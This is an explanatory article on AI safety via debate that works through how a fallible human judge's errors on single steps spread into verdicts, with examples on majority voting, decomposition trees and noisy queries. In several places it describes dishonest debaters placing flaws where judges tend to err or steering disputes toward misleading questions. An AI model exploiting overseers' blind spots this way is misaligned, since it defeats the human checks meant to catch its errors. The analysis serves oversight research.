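# Fallible judges in debate and interactive proofs: how errors on single steps affect the verdict

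## What does the human judge do in a debate protocol, and where is perfection assumed?

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work is too long or too specialised for a person to check directly. Two AI systems argue over an answer in front of a human judge, and training rewards whichever system the judge declares the winner. The debaters narrow their disagreement to one small point, and the judge rules on that point without reviewing all the work. The theory behind the method comes from computational complexity, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. Most of the theorems assume that the judge's ruling is correct. Real judges sometimes get even small points wrong, so it matters what the theorems require of the judge, and at which steps.

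### Checking an expert

*Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020), an account of debate research at OpenAI, describes a layperson who hires a physicist to answer physics questions and pays according to how good the answers look. This encourages lazy and incorrect answers. The layperson needs a procedure under which the physicist does best by answering correctly.

Complexity theorists study such procedures as interactive proofs. In an interactive proof, an untrusted prover, who may be very powerful, exchanges messages with a verifier, who has little time and must then accept or reject the prover's claim. The physicist is a prover and the layperson is a verifier. Debate has two provers, the debaters, and the judge is the verifier.

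A good protocol needs two guarantees. Completeness means that the verifier accepts a true claim with high probability when it is defended honestly. Soundness means that the verifier rejects a false claim with high probability, whatever its defender does. Either is trivial to achieve alone, since a verifier who accepts everything has perfect completeness but no soundness. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) sets probability thresholds for both guarantees in debates where Alice defends a claim and Bob attacks it. If the claim is true and Alice is honest, the verifier must accept with probability at least c > 1/2, whatever Bob does. If the claim is false and Bob is honest, the verifier must accept with probability at most s < 1/2, whatever Alice does. When c = 1 and s = 0, the honest side always wins.

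A layperson can check some claims without a debate. If an expert says that 8,633 is not prime and gives the factors 89 and 97, the layperson only has to multiply them. Interaction with even a single prover makes it possible to check far more claims, but the classical methods require a mathematically exact description of what is being checked, and human judgement has no such description. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the main theorems on single-prover interactive proofs become false once the computation consults a black box. They restore efficient checking by making two provers compete.

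### The 2018 proposal

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the competition in *AI safety via debate*. Both debaters see a question, state their answers, and then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as to choose whoever said the most useful true thing. One debater's win is the other's loss. The scheme relies on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and Irving and colleagues say that whether this is true in any given setting is an empirical question.

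"AI safety via debate" gives the example of choosing a holiday. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until neither side can say anything more that would change the judge's mind. The judge may well be wrong along the way. Bali looks obviously right until the passport comes up, and then Alaska looks right until Bob mentions the faster service. These mistakes do no harm, because people act only on the judge's final opinion.

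To find out which questions such debates could settle, Irving and colleagues replaced the human with a fast algorithm that reads a statement and outputs true or false. Alone, the algorithm can handle only the questions it could already solve. If one expert supplies evidence for it to check, it can also handle questions like the one about factors. If a second expert can reply, Alice needs a statement that survives every possible answer from Bob, which adds a layer to the problem, and each further exchange adds another.

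This ladder ends with the result usually written DEBATE = PSPACE. If two debaters play perfectly in front of a fast judge who makes no mistakes, the debate can settle exactly those questions that a computer could settle with a moderate amount of memory, however long the computer would need. "Moderate" means that the memory grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns belongs to this class, and so does counting all the primes below a number hundreds of digits long.

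Irving and colleagues offer the result as an analogy and do not expect real systems to reach all of PSPACE. The result assumes ideal debaters as well as an ideal judge. A real Bob may know that an argument contains a flaw and still be unable to find it. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it can occur even when the judge is flawless.

### Sixteen steps and one ruling

A judge with little time can settle a dispute over a very long calculation by repeatedly halving the part in dispute.

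A computation starts with 1 and repeats the same step 16 times, multiplying by 3 and keeping the last two digits. The values run 1, 3, 9, 27, 81, 43 and so on, and the sixteenth step gives 21. Alice claims it gives 51. Her mistake is at step 11, where she turned 49 into 57 instead of 47, and she did the remaining steps correctly. Bob disputes the result. In each round Alice states the value at the midpoint of the disputed stretch, and Bob picks the half he thinks is wrong.

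| Round | Disputed stretch | Alice's midpoint | Half that Bob picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | steps 1 to 16, from 1 to 51 | 61 after step 8 (correct) | second |
| 2 | steps 9 to 16, from 61 to 51 | 71 after step 12 (should be 41) | first |
| 3 | steps 9 to 12, from 61 to 71 | 49 after step 10 (correct) | second |
| 4 | steps 11 to 12, from 49 to 71 | 57 after step 11 (should be 47) | first |

After four rounds one step remains, from 49 to 57. The judge multiplies 49 by 3, gets 147, keeps 47, and declares Bob the winner.

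If Alice gives the wrong end value for a stretch, Bob can always find a false half to pick. Her midpoint is either wrong, which makes the first half false, or right, which makes the second half false. An honest Alice is safe because all her values are correct, so every sequence of choices by Bob ends at a correct step. Doubling the length of the calculation adds one round, so a calculation of about a million steps takes 20 rounds.

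Now suppose that the judge makes a mistake in the last multiplication, gets 157, and keeps 57. Alice then wins with a false answer, even though Bob played perfectly and 15 of the 16 steps were sound, because the verdict depends only on the judge's ruling on step 11.

In a second version of the same dispute, Alice writes out all 16 values at once, Bob points to step 11, and the judge checks only that step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) give both protocols. They pair the written-out one with cross-examination, in which the judge or a debater can question separate copies of a debater. The copies cannot communicate with each other, so questioning them can expose inconsistent answers. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) uses the written-out form to show that the amount the judge must read can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the calculation's length.

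Under halving, the judge has to look over every midpoint that Alice states, which is easy when the midpoint is a two-digit number and hard when it is the entire memory of a large program. If Alice writes everything out instead, this work falls on her rather than the judge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how a programmer defending a software change this way would need documentation so complete that it already answers every plausible criticism. Halving lets the debaters spell out only the part in dispute.

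When the judge makes mistakes, the choice between the two versions matters less than one might expect. In both, Bob can ask the judge to rule on any of the 16 steps, and that ruling becomes the verdict.

### Where the perfect judge enters

Theorists represent human judgement by an oracle, a black box that answers any question in a single step. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), all earlier theoretical work on debate does this. In the paper's own protocol, Alice splits her claim into sub-claims, Bob picks one, Alice splits that one again, and so on down a decomposition tree until they reach a leaf, a question for the judge to answer directly. Alice wins if her answer to that question matches the oracle's. Otherwise Bob wins.

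The proofs of both guarantees depend on that rule, and the steps that use it would fail if the oracle could be mistaken. In the proof of completeness, an honest Alice has the right answer at the leaf, so the oracle agrees with her and she wins. In the proof of soundness, Bob has some chance of steering the debate to a leaf that Alice answered wrongly, where the oracle disagrees with her and she loses.

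The oracle cannot be mistaken in this model, because Li and colleagues define the right answer at a leaf as the oracle's answer and derive the right answers higher up the tree from those at the leaves. The 2018 model works the same way, with the fast algorithm in the oracle's place. In the 2023 paper, the correct answer is whatever a given set of instructions produces when the oracle answers every question that calls for human judgement. So the theorems show that a short debate agrees with a long procedure in which the same judge answers every question. Irving describes debate similarly in an online comment, as a method for speeding up the evaluation of a large computation.

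A mistake about the world therefore cannot count as an error in such a theorem. In an example from the 2025 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, one AI system writes a large change to a program, another attacks it, and the dispute narrows to which version of a software library the live system uses. A human can look that up quickly. Suppose we add that the company's internal notes point to the wrong machine, so this judge, like any other employee, reports the wrong version. The oracle's answer is then the wrong version, but it is correct by definition. If Alice's faulty code depends on that answer, her claim counts as true, and a debate that accepts it fully meets the completeness guarantee even though the program crashes.

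Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, writes that the complexity models assume the full computation, run with human answers, is already safe, despite both occasional noise in the answers and questions that people reliably get wrong. Irving calls this a lot to ask. In the online comment, Irving adds that systematic human bias can break the full computation regardless of how well debate imitates it. The 2023 paper lists fallible human judgement among its open problems, including whether its results could extend to an oracle that is wrong on some subset of questions.

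The judge must also confirm that the answers to the sub-claims would settle the claim above them. Li and colleagues assume a simple rule for combining answers, which all parties accept at the outset and people can easily verify. In the 16-step calculation, the rule is that the whole is correct if both halves are. The rule is less clear in ordinary arguments. In the practice debates that Barnes and colleagues ran on physics puzzles, the dishonest side often broke the problem down in the wrong way and then made claims that were individually true. A judge could rule correctly on every leaf of such an argument and still reach a false verdict.

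### Kinds of error

If "right" means true of the world, a ruling can be wrong in two ways. In a false rejection, the judge calls a correct step wrong, as when a cashier refuses a genuine banknote. In a false acceptance, the judge calls a wrong step correct, as when the cashier takes a forged note. We write α for the rate of false rejections and β for the rate of false acceptances, or e for both when they are equal.

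False rejections damage completeness, because an honest Alice can lose on a correct step. False acceptances damage soundness. In everyday checking, a false rejection may only waste a good answer, but in a debate it also gives the win to a Bob who attacked the step without cause. If the verdict is also the training signal, both kinds of error reward dishonesty.

The other distinction is between random and systematic errors. A random error varies independently between judges or occasions, so asking again and taking the majority answer usually corrects it. If someone adding up a restaurant bill reads a 7 as a 1, a friend who checks the sum probably won't make the same mistake. A systematic error is one that most judges make on the same question. If most members of a quiz team believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a majority vote will give the wrong answer.

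Psychology gives reasons to expect debate judges to make systematic errors. Irving and colleagues worried in 2018 about belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether you already believe its conclusion. They asked whether any reply from Bob could win over a judge who already believes Alice's false opening statement. They supposed that debate works above some threshold of judging ability, and left it to experiments to find out whether people are above it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, likewise warn that human evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors in this kind of oversight.

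The two distinctions are independent, so a false acceptance may be a momentary slip or a belief that nearly everyone shares. A fixed oracle gives the same answer every time, so a model that uses one leaves out slips, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues needed a separate theorem for judges whose answers vary at random. The fixed-oracle model does include shared false beliefs, but it counts them as true because they are the oracle's answers.

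## How does an error rate on one step become an error rate for the verdict?

A judge who gets 1% of steps wrong may give wrong verdicts 1% of the time or almost all the time, depending on how the protocol uses the rulings. The judge may check every step, carry each answer forward into the next question, or rule on one step that the debaters have singled out.

### When every step must pass

The most obvious way to check an argument is to go through all n steps and accept it only if every step passes. A correct argument then has n chances to fail. If the judge rejects each correct step with probability α, and the errors are independent, the argument survives with probability

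(1 − α)^n

At α = 1%, a judge wrongly rejects an average of one correct step in 100. Such a judge accepts 37% of correct 100-step arguments and about 0.004% of correct 1,000-step arguments.

Laplace gave an early version of this calculation in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*. If a report passes through twenty witnesses, each reliable with probability 9/10, the chance that it arrives intact is below 1/8. Laplace compared this to looking at an object through panes of glass, where one pane hides nothing but a fairly small stack blocks the view.

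An argument with exactly one wrong step gets through if the judge misses that step and passes all the others, which has probability

β(1 − α)^(n−1)

With α = 1%, β = 20% and 100 steps, the judge accepts an argument for a false claim 7% of the time. This is lower than the 20% chance of missing the flaw itself only because the judge often raises a false alarm on one of the other 99 steps. Such false alarms also make the judge reject most correct arguments.

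Dividing one formula by the other shows that the judge is (1 − α)/β times as likely to accept a correct argument as one with a single flaw, or about 5 times here. This ratio doesn't depend on n, so an acceptance is equally good evidence at any length, although acceptances become very rare as n grows. A rejection becomes useless as evidence, because at 1,000 steps the judge rejects nearly everything.

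*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) uses the same product for AI models that check proofs in formal logic and must also locate the first error. The probability that a model finds a flaw at line j is (1 − α)^(j−1)(1 − β), because it must pass the j − 1 correct lines above the flaw and then catch it. With α = 0.1% and β = 1%, a model finds a flaw at line 100 about 90% of the time.

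On 300 proofs, 90% of them under 50 lines, accuracy fell more slowly with length than a constant error rate per line would suggest. But Arkoudas and Batzoglou found poor accuracy on long proofs when they gave four leading models 50 proofs of 720 to 987 lines. Nine of the proofs contained one planted error each. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, gave the right verdict on 69%, less than the 82% it would have scored by answering "correct" every time. Even if all its mistakes were rejections of correct proofs, an error rate of about 0.06% per line would be enough to explain them. The long proofs also had more deeply nested assumptions, so length may not be the only cause.

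*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes an AI checker that accepts a proof only when it has verified every step. To reduce false alarms, the checker looks again at any step where it finds a flaw before rejecting the proof. Suppose this second look clears half of the false alarms, so that α drops from 1% to 0.5%. A correct 100-step argument then passes 61% of the time instead of 37%, though the second look may also let some real errors through.

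### How much depends on independence

The product (1 − α)^n applies when errors on different steps are independent. Suppose the judge makes no errors on 99 days out of 100 and rejects everything on the remaining day. The error rate per step is still 1%, but a correct argument of any length survives 99% of the time. Or suppose the judge always rejects exactly one step, picked at random, in each 100-step argument. The error rate per step is again 1%, but no correct argument survives. For a correct 100-step argument, a 1% error rate per step is therefore compatible with any survival rate from 0 to 99%.

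*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) replaces independence with a weaker condition. In its model, one AI system defends a claim, and a person checks details of it round by round, rejecting the claim as soon as a check fails. Suppose that in each round, whatever happened in earlier rounds, the system answers adequately with probability at least a, and the person then checks the answer correctly with probability at least c. A true claim then passes n rounds with probability at least (ac)^n. The rounds may affect one another as long as these probabilities never fall below a and c. If the person gets tired, the later rounds need a lower c.

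A false claim can pass even a properly done check, because the person may be checking the wrong place. If the chance of this is at most q, and the person does the check properly with probability c, then a false claim passes with probability at most 1 − c(1 − q). This bound assumes the worst case, in which every botched check passes the claim.

Every check here tests the same claim again, so an extra check helps catch false claims but also gives true ones another chance to fail. Zhang and colleagues give an example with q = 20%, an AI system that always answers adequately, and a person whose reliability starts at 98.5% and drops by 0.1 percentage points per round. They want to accept at most 10% of false claims and reject at most 20% of true ones. Their bounds guarantee both for reviews of 2 to 11 checks. One check is too few to guarantee the limit for false claims, and 12 are too many to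 guarantee the limit for true ones.

Holding α fixed while n grows is also misleading, because people usually split an argument to make each step easier. Zhang and colleagues give the example of checking the product of two matrices (grids of numbers). A person can redo the whole multiplication or, with the same total effort, run five quick randomised tests. Under their assumed difficulty levels, redoing the multiplication accepts a wrong product with probability at most 6.2% and a right one with probability at least 93.8%, while the five tests accept a wrong product with probability at most 3.3% and a right one with probability at least 91.1%. The numbers are invented for illustration, but they show that smaller steps can reduce false acceptances with a modest increase in false rejections.

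### When each answer feeds the next

Suppose a judge reads a log of 100 entries, each recording whether someone flipped a light switch, and keeps track of whether the light is on. If the judge misreads one entry, they will be wrong about the light from then on, unless they misread another.

Let e be the chance of misreading an entry, and r_k the chance that the tally is right after k entries. The tally is right after the next entry if it was right and the judge reads correctly, or if it was wrong and the judge makes a second mistake that cancels the first:

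r_(k+1) = r_k(1 − e) + (1 − r_k)e

Subtracting 1/2 from both sides gives

r_(k+1) − 1/2 = (1 − 2e)(r_k − 1/2)

so each entry shrinks the judge's advantage over a coin toss by the factor 1 − 2e. The judge starts out certain, with r_0 = 1, and after n entries

r_n = (1 + (1 − 2e)^n)/2

When e = 1%, the final answer is right about 91% of the time after 10 entries, 57% after 100, and 50% after 1,000.

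Laplace, in *On the Probability of Testimonies*, calculated the reliability of a chain of witnesses in much the same way, one witness at a time. If the twenty witnesses from before pass on a yes-or-no fact, and each reverses it with probability 1/10, the last report is right 50.6% of the time. This doesn't show that the testimony is good, because the chance that nobody made a mistake is 12%, and the other 38% comes from an even number of mistakes cancelling out.

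The formula holds only if the errors are independent and every error flips the result. If the error rate varies between steps, the power becomes a product of the separate factors 1 − 2e. A single step on which the judge guesses has e = 1/2 and a factor of zero, which makes the whole product zero and the verdict no better than a guess. Most arguments are less fragile than a log of switch flips, because a wrong answer often makes no difference to the next step.

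Even so, the calculation matters for the theorems on debate, because they count a verdict as correct when it matches the result of a long procedure in which the judge answers every question. If that procedure works like the light-switch log and the judge makes independent errors on 1% of the questions, the result is close to worthless after a few hundred questions, and a debate that reproduced it perfectly would be no better.

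### When the debaters pick the step

In the 16-step multiplication, the debaters narrowed their dispute to one step and the judge ruled only on that step, so errors do not add up across steps. If the judge is wrong 1% of the time on each step, the verdict is wrong 1% of the time, whether the calculation has 16 steps or 16 million. This does not require errors on different steps to be independent, because the judge makes only one ruling.

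The verdict's error rate depends on the judge's error rate on the step that the debaters choose, which can be far from the average. For example, a judge might have an average false-rejection rate of 2% across the 100 steps of a correct argument, but wrongly reject one hard step 40% of the time and each of the other 99 about 1.6% of the time.

If someone picked a step at random, the judge would wrongly reject the argument 2% of the time. But Bob picks the step, and a dishonest Bob who knows about the hard step will pick that one, so the honest Alice loses 40% of the time.

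The same hard step would hardly matter if the judge checked all 100 steps. The correct argument would survive only about 12% of the time, compared with 13% if every step had an error rate of 2%. The result depends mostly on the average error rate when the judge checks every step, but entirely on the worst step's error rate when the judge checks one chosen step.

When Alice is dishonest, she can put her flaw at the step where the judge is most likely to overlook it, and an honest Bob has to attack that step because everything else is correct. Bob is better off if her false conclusion requires several wrong steps, since he can then point to the one the judge will most easily recognise as wrong. Either way, the dishonest debater must know which steps the judge is likely to misjudge, and experiments are needed to find out whether trained debaters learn this.

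Length also matters indirectly. The judge rules only once, but the debaters choose the step, and a longer argument gives them more places to look for one that the judge is likely to get wrong. Suppose that one step in 1,000, scattered at random, is of a kind that the judge usually gets wrong. An argument of 100 steps has a 10% chance of containing at least one such step. The chance rises to 63% at 1,000 steps and nearly 100% at 10,000.

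*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) gives a formal model in which the verdict of a debate depends on one ruling in this way. The debaters always end in disagreement, and the judge then picks the correct side with a probability q that depends on the judge's ability and on what the debaters have said. The debate's accuracy is at most about q, apart from a small allowance for judges who choose neither debater's answer. For a weak judge, q is close to 1/2, so the verdict is close to a coin toss however capable the debaters are. This error rate is higher than the 1% and 2% rates above because the model does not assume that the disputed point ends up easy.

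### When the judge must also approve each split

A single ruling is enough only if the judge isn't needed until the end. If the judge must also approve the split at each level of the decomposition tree, each approval is another ruling that could be wrong.

Irving and colleagues use the example of counting primes. Suppose Alice claims there are 168 primes below 1,000. She splits this into 95 below 500 and 73 between 500 and 1,000. The judge checks that 95 and 73 make 168, and Bob picks the half he disputes. After about ten rounds of this, only one number remains. Irving and colleagues point out that the judge only has to add and subtract along the way and then check whether that number is prime.

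That makes about ten sums and one final answer for the judge to check. If the judge wrongly rejects a correct sum or a correct final answer 1% of the time, independently, an honest Alice passes all eleven checks with probability 0.99^11, or about 90%. The errors add up again, but only along one path through the tree. For a tree with about a million leaves, the judge checks 20 sums and one final answer, and an honest Alice passes every check about 81% of the time.

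This table shows the chance that a correct argument gets the right outcome when every kind of ruling has an independent error rate of 1%.

| Steps in the argument | Every step must pass | Each answer feeds the next | One step, chosen by the debaters | One path, with every split approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 85% | 86% | 99% | 95% |
| 128 | 28% | 54% | 99% | 92% |
| 1,024 | 0.003% | 50% | 99% | 90% |

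A judge can easily add two numbers, but may struggle to tell whether three considerations together settle a question of policy or physics. If the judge wrongly rejects 5% of good splits, an honest Alice gets through 20 splits and the final ruling only 35% of the time.

A dishonest Alice can also exploit the judge's approvals. Suppose she claims 169 primes and splits them into 95 and 73, hoping that the judge will add wrongly. Both counts are correct, but they add up to 168. If the judge approves the sum, Bob has no false claim left to attack further down, and Alice wins. Barnes and colleagues saw this kind of bad breakdown in their practice debates on physics.

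Either of two changes to the protocol reduces the number of approvals. In the first, the judge examines a split only if Bob objects to it, and that ruling decides the debate. The judge again makes only one ruling, so the verdict has the error rate of whichever split or leaf Bob chose. In the second, the debaters use splits that a machine can check, as with the combining rule of Li and colleagues. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' work on prover-estimator debate splits the run of a program using a record of the symbol it writes at each moment, so how the pieces fit together follows from how the program works. Human error can then enter only at the questions that call for human judgement.

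### Twenty reads for a million bits

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits that the judge must read, counting both the original input and the debaters' messages, in a debate that the honest side can always win. The debaters may write as much as they like.

The main upper bound concerns circuits. A circuit is a network of simple logic gates, each of which turns two bits into one. If a circuit with s gates can answer a question, then the debate query complexity of that question is at most

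log(s) + 3

where the logarithm is to base 2.

The proof is a version of the written-out debate. Alice claims that the circuit outputs 0 and writes down the output of every gate. Bob either accepts her computation or points to one gate. The judge reads the number of that gate, which takes log(s) bits, and then three more bits: the values Alice gave for the gate and its two inputs. Bob wins if the gate's output does not follow from its inputs, or if he pointed to the final gate and Alice wrote 1 there, which contradicts her claim. Otherwise Alice wins.

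If Alice's claim is true, she can write down the correct values, and Bob has no error to point to. If it is false, she must either write 1 at the final gate or make an error at an earlier gate, and Bob can point to the error.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a judge needs only around 20 queries for an input of a million bits, since 2^20 is about a million. The exact number depends on the circuit. The bound is 23 queries for a million gates and 43 for a trillion. They also prove that a judge needs at least log(n) queries for any question whose answer depends on all n bits of the input, so the number cannot go much below 20 for such questions.

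The verdict depends heavily on each of these few reads. If the judge misreads each bit with probability 1%, independently, the chance of misreading at least one of 20 is 1 − 0.99^20, or 18%. For 43 reads it is 35%. Without independence, the chance for 20 reads could be anywhere from 1% to 20%. The paper assumes that every read is accurate, since its verifier is a machine that follows fixed rules. One section considers a verifier that picks at random which bits to read, but it still reads them correctly.

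Reading errors in this protocol damage soundness much more than completeness, because most of them can change the verdict only when Alice's claim is false. In the million-gate circuit, 20 of the 23 bits the judge reads are the address of the gate Bob has chosen. If Alice is honest and the judge misreads the address, the judge checks some other gate, finds it correct, and Alice still wins as she should. Only an error in the last three reads can make her lose, so her risk is at most about 3%. If Alice has planted a single flaw, a judge who misreads the address checks a correct gate instead, and Alice wins with a false claim. The chance of that is about 18%, before counting errors in the last three reads.

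Errors in reading the address are easy to prevent, because software can open the gate Bob selected without the judge reading its number. The last three reads can't be automated this way when they stand for questions of human judgement, such as whether a paragraph supports a conclusion.

### From wrong verdicts to wrong training

If the verdict is also the training signal, errors can grow again after the debate. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study a learner that proposes answers to a series of questions. A debate follows each answer, and the learner sees the judge's verdict but never the true answer. It has to work out from these verdicts how the judge decides.

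For every constant d greater than 1, Lechner and colleagues construct problems on which the best deterministic learner gives at most d wrong answers in total when all verdicts are right. If k of the verdicts are wrong, every learner can be forced into a number of wrong answers that grows in proportion to d times k. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees a label after each question, k wrong labels lead to about k wrong answers plus terms that grow more slowly. With d = 10 and 50 wrong verdicts, the learner could give on the order of 500 wrong answers instead of a number closer to 50. Because the problems are specially constructed, the result shows how much harm wrong verdicts can do but does not predict what would happen in a typical training run.

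## When do repeated and layered checks remove errors, and when do they multiply them?

The obvious remedy for an unreliable ruling is to put the same question to several judges and go with the majority. Suppose an odd number m of judges answer independently, and each is wrong with probability e. The majority is then wrong with probability

Σ C(m, k) e^k (1 − e)^(m−k), summed over k from (m + 1)/2 to m

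where k is the number of judges who get it wrong, and C(m, k) is the number of ways to pick k judges out of m. For five judges this comes to

10e³(1 − e)² + 5e⁴(1 − e) + e⁵

If five judges each err independently 20% of the time, their majority verdict is wrong only 5.8% of the time. Voting helps much less when each judge is wrong 40% of the time, because the majority is still wrong 32% of the time. When each judge is wrong 60% of the time, voting raises the error rate to 68%.

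Voting strengthens whichever answer the judges already lean towards, so it helps only on questions that a typical judge gets right more often than not. The number of judges needed also rises steeply as each judge's error rate approaches 50%. Bringing the majority's error rate below 1% takes 13 judges if each is wrong 20% of the time, but about 130 if each is wrong 40% of the time. The same limit applies to computers built with three copies of each part. Lyons warned that such redundancy is of little use, and can even do harm, if the single part is unreliable.

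### Judges who share their mistakes

The formula assumes that judges err independently, but real judges have read the same textbooks and hear the same debaters. Suppose all five judges reason the same way 30% of the time, so they are all right or all wrong together, and otherwise err independently. Each judge is still wrong 20% of the time. The majority is then wrong 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 5.8%, or about 10% of the time, and adding judges cannot bring this below 6%.

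Judges can also make the same mistake because some questions mislead most of them. Suppose each judge is wrong 15% of the time on nine questions in ten and 65% of the time on the tenth, which again averages 20%. A majority of five is wrong on 10% of all questions. Eleven judges do slightly better, at 8.8%, but a very large panel is wrong on about 10% again, because it gets almost every ordinary question right and almost every misleading one wrong. A single judge has a 35% chance of being right on a misleading question, so a dishonest debater who can steer the dispute towards such questions would rather face a large panel than one person.

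Watts and Sokol, in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, tested a method in which one model writes a reply, six AI checkers vote on it, and the model writes a new one if fewer than four approve. In one test, a user's scripted objection led GPT-4o-mini, an older small model, to give a wrong answer to a maths problem 62% of the time. The vote cut this to 15.6%. In the other, a customer-service bot revealed a secret password in 22% of its replies, and the vote cut this to 3.2%.

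Watts and Sokol also predicted these results under two assumptions. The predicted password rate was 2.2% if every bad reply was equally likely to win a checker's approval, and 4.2% if some bad replies fooled more checkers than others. The measured rate fell between the two. The choice of assumption matters more when the target failure rate is lower. For the maths problem, each tenfold cut in failures adds 3.8 times the price of an unchecked reply under the simpler assumption, and 9.9 times under the more realistic one. Their proof that failures can become arbitrarily rare also requires that some good reply wins approval more often than every bad one.

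### What it costs to compute with noisy answers

Even when errors are independent, a long argument needs more repetition per step than a short one, because there are more steps at which the majority could go wrong. Suppose each judge is wrong 10% of the time, and we want a 99% chance that the majority is right on every step. This takes 19 judges per step for an argument with 1,000 steps, and 31 for one with a million. The number of judges per step grows only with the logarithm of the argument's length, but the total rises from 19,000 rulings to 31 million.

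In *Computing with Noisy Information*, Feige, Raghavan and colleagues (1994) worked out when the extra repetition is unavoidable. In their model, an algorithm must answer a question about N hidden bits. It can query any bit as often as it likes, but each reply is wrong with some fixed probability, independently of the others. The probability that the final answer is wrong must be at most Q. Whatever the question, the algorithm can meet this limit by querying each bit about log(N/Q) times and taking the majority reply for each, which uses on the order of N log(N/Q) queries in total.

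Feige and colleagues proved that no method does fundamentally better for some questions, such as parity (whether the number of 1s is even). The log of light-switch flips has this form, since every misread entry reverses the final answer. Other questions, such as AND (whether all the bits are 1) and OR (whether at least one is), need only on the order of N log(1/Q) queries, so the number of repetitions per bit does not grow with N. Without noise, parity, AND and OR all take N queries. Deciding whether at least K bits are 1 takes on the order of N log(m/Q) noisy queries, where m is the smaller of K and N − K, so the number of queries is highest when K is near half of N.

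Repeating some comparisons more than others reduces the total number needed. To find the largest of N numbers using unreliable comparisons, Feige and colleagues hold a knockout tournament. They compare each pair once in the first round, three times in the second, five times in the third, and so on. Only one pairing per round involves the largest number, so mistakes in the others cannot eliminate it. Later rounds have fewer pairings, so the total stays low even though each pair is compared more often. A tournament of 1,024 numbers takes 3,049 comparisons, about three per number, and the chance of losing the largest number is at most a constant multiple of the error rate of one comparison.

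An argument in which every step must hold is a logical AND of its steps, so one bad step makes it fail. A panel looking for a bad step can therefore check most steps briefly and return only to those that seem suspicious. In a debate, Bob does the searching, and the panel can use all its votes on the step he picks.

Gu, Li and Xu (2026) proved in *A Unified Lower Bound on the Noisy Query Complexity of Boolean Functions* that answering any yes-or-no question about N bits takes at least a constant times I log I noisy queries, where I is the question's total influence. Total influence is the number of bits that would each change the answer if flipped on their own, averaged over all possible inputs. For parity, flipping any bit changes the answer, so I equals N. For an AND of many bits, a random input almost always contains several 0s, so flipping one bit almost never changes the answer and I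 is close to zero.

All of these results apply only to random errors.

### Layers of votes and layers of conditions

In a decomposition tree, the rulings at one level depend on the answers from the level below, and the rule for combining those answers determines whether errors shrink or grow on the way up.

Suppose a claim rests on three independent lines of evidence, any two of which are enough to establish it. Each of those rests on three more, and so on down. If each answer at one level is wrong with probability e, the majority of three is wrong with probability

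3e² − 2e³

An error rate of 10% becomes 2.8% after one layer and 0.2% after two.

Now suppose that the claim holds only if all three sub-claims hold, and that all three are in fact true. A single false rejection is enough to sink it, so the error rate becomes

1 − (1 − e)³

and 10% turns into 27% after one layer and 61% after two.

Accepting a claim only when all three of its sub-claims pass helps catch false claims. If all three sub-claims are false and each independently slips through 10% of the time, the main claim slips through only 0.1% of the time. Accepting the claim when any one sub-claim passes instead rejects fewer true claims but lets more false ones through. A majority vote reduces both kinds of error, but only if the three sub-claims are separate grounds for the same conclusion. It would be the wrong rule for deciding whether a house is safe to buy, for example, because the roof,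 the wiring and the foundations must all be sound, and good reports on the roof don't make up for bad wiring.

The buyer can still hire three surveyors for each part and take the majority verdict on each. If every surveyor wrongly condemns a sound part 10% of the time, the majority does so 2.8% of the time, and the buyer wrongly rejects the house 8.2% of the time. This is slightly below the 10% error rate of a single surveyor on one part, so the majority votes more than offset the errors added by requiring all three parts to pass. If the same arrangement repeats at every level of a tree, the error rate keeps falling if it starts below about 13% and grows if it starts above that.

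### When the person combining the answers also errs

These figures assume that nobody makes a mistake in combining the three answers. Von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, dropped that assumption. The lectures concern machines built from unreliable parts, but the same calculation applies to a judge who should report the majority of three answers and instead reports the opposite with probability δ. The new error rate is

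e′ = δ + (1 − 2δ)(3e² − 2e³)

It is easier to see what happens over many layers by tracking the advantage over a coin toss. Write e = (1 − a)/2, so that a = 1 means always right and a = 0 means guessing. Substituting this into the formula gives

a′ = (1 − 2δ)(3a/2 − a³/2)

When a is small, the a³ term hardly matters, and each layer multiplies the advantage by (3/2)(1 − 2δ). This factor is greater than 1 only if δ is below 1/6. Below that threshold, repeated layers bring the error rate to a stable level of

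½(1 − √((1 − 6δ)/(1 − 2δ)))

which is roughly δ + 3δ² when δ is small. At 1/6 or above, each layer loses more than the vote gains, and the result drifts towards a coin toss however good the original answers were.

The table starts from answers that are wrong 10% of the time.

| Rule at each layer | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | Many layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three, δ = 0 | 2.8% | 0.2% | 0.002% | 0% |
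| Majority of three, δ = 5% | 7.5% | 6.5% | 6.1% | 5.9% |
| Majority of three, δ = 15% | 17% | 20% | 23% | 31% |
| Majority of three, δ = 20% | 22% | 27% | 31% | 50% |
| All three must pass, sub-claims true, δ = 0 | 27% | 61% | 94% | 100% |

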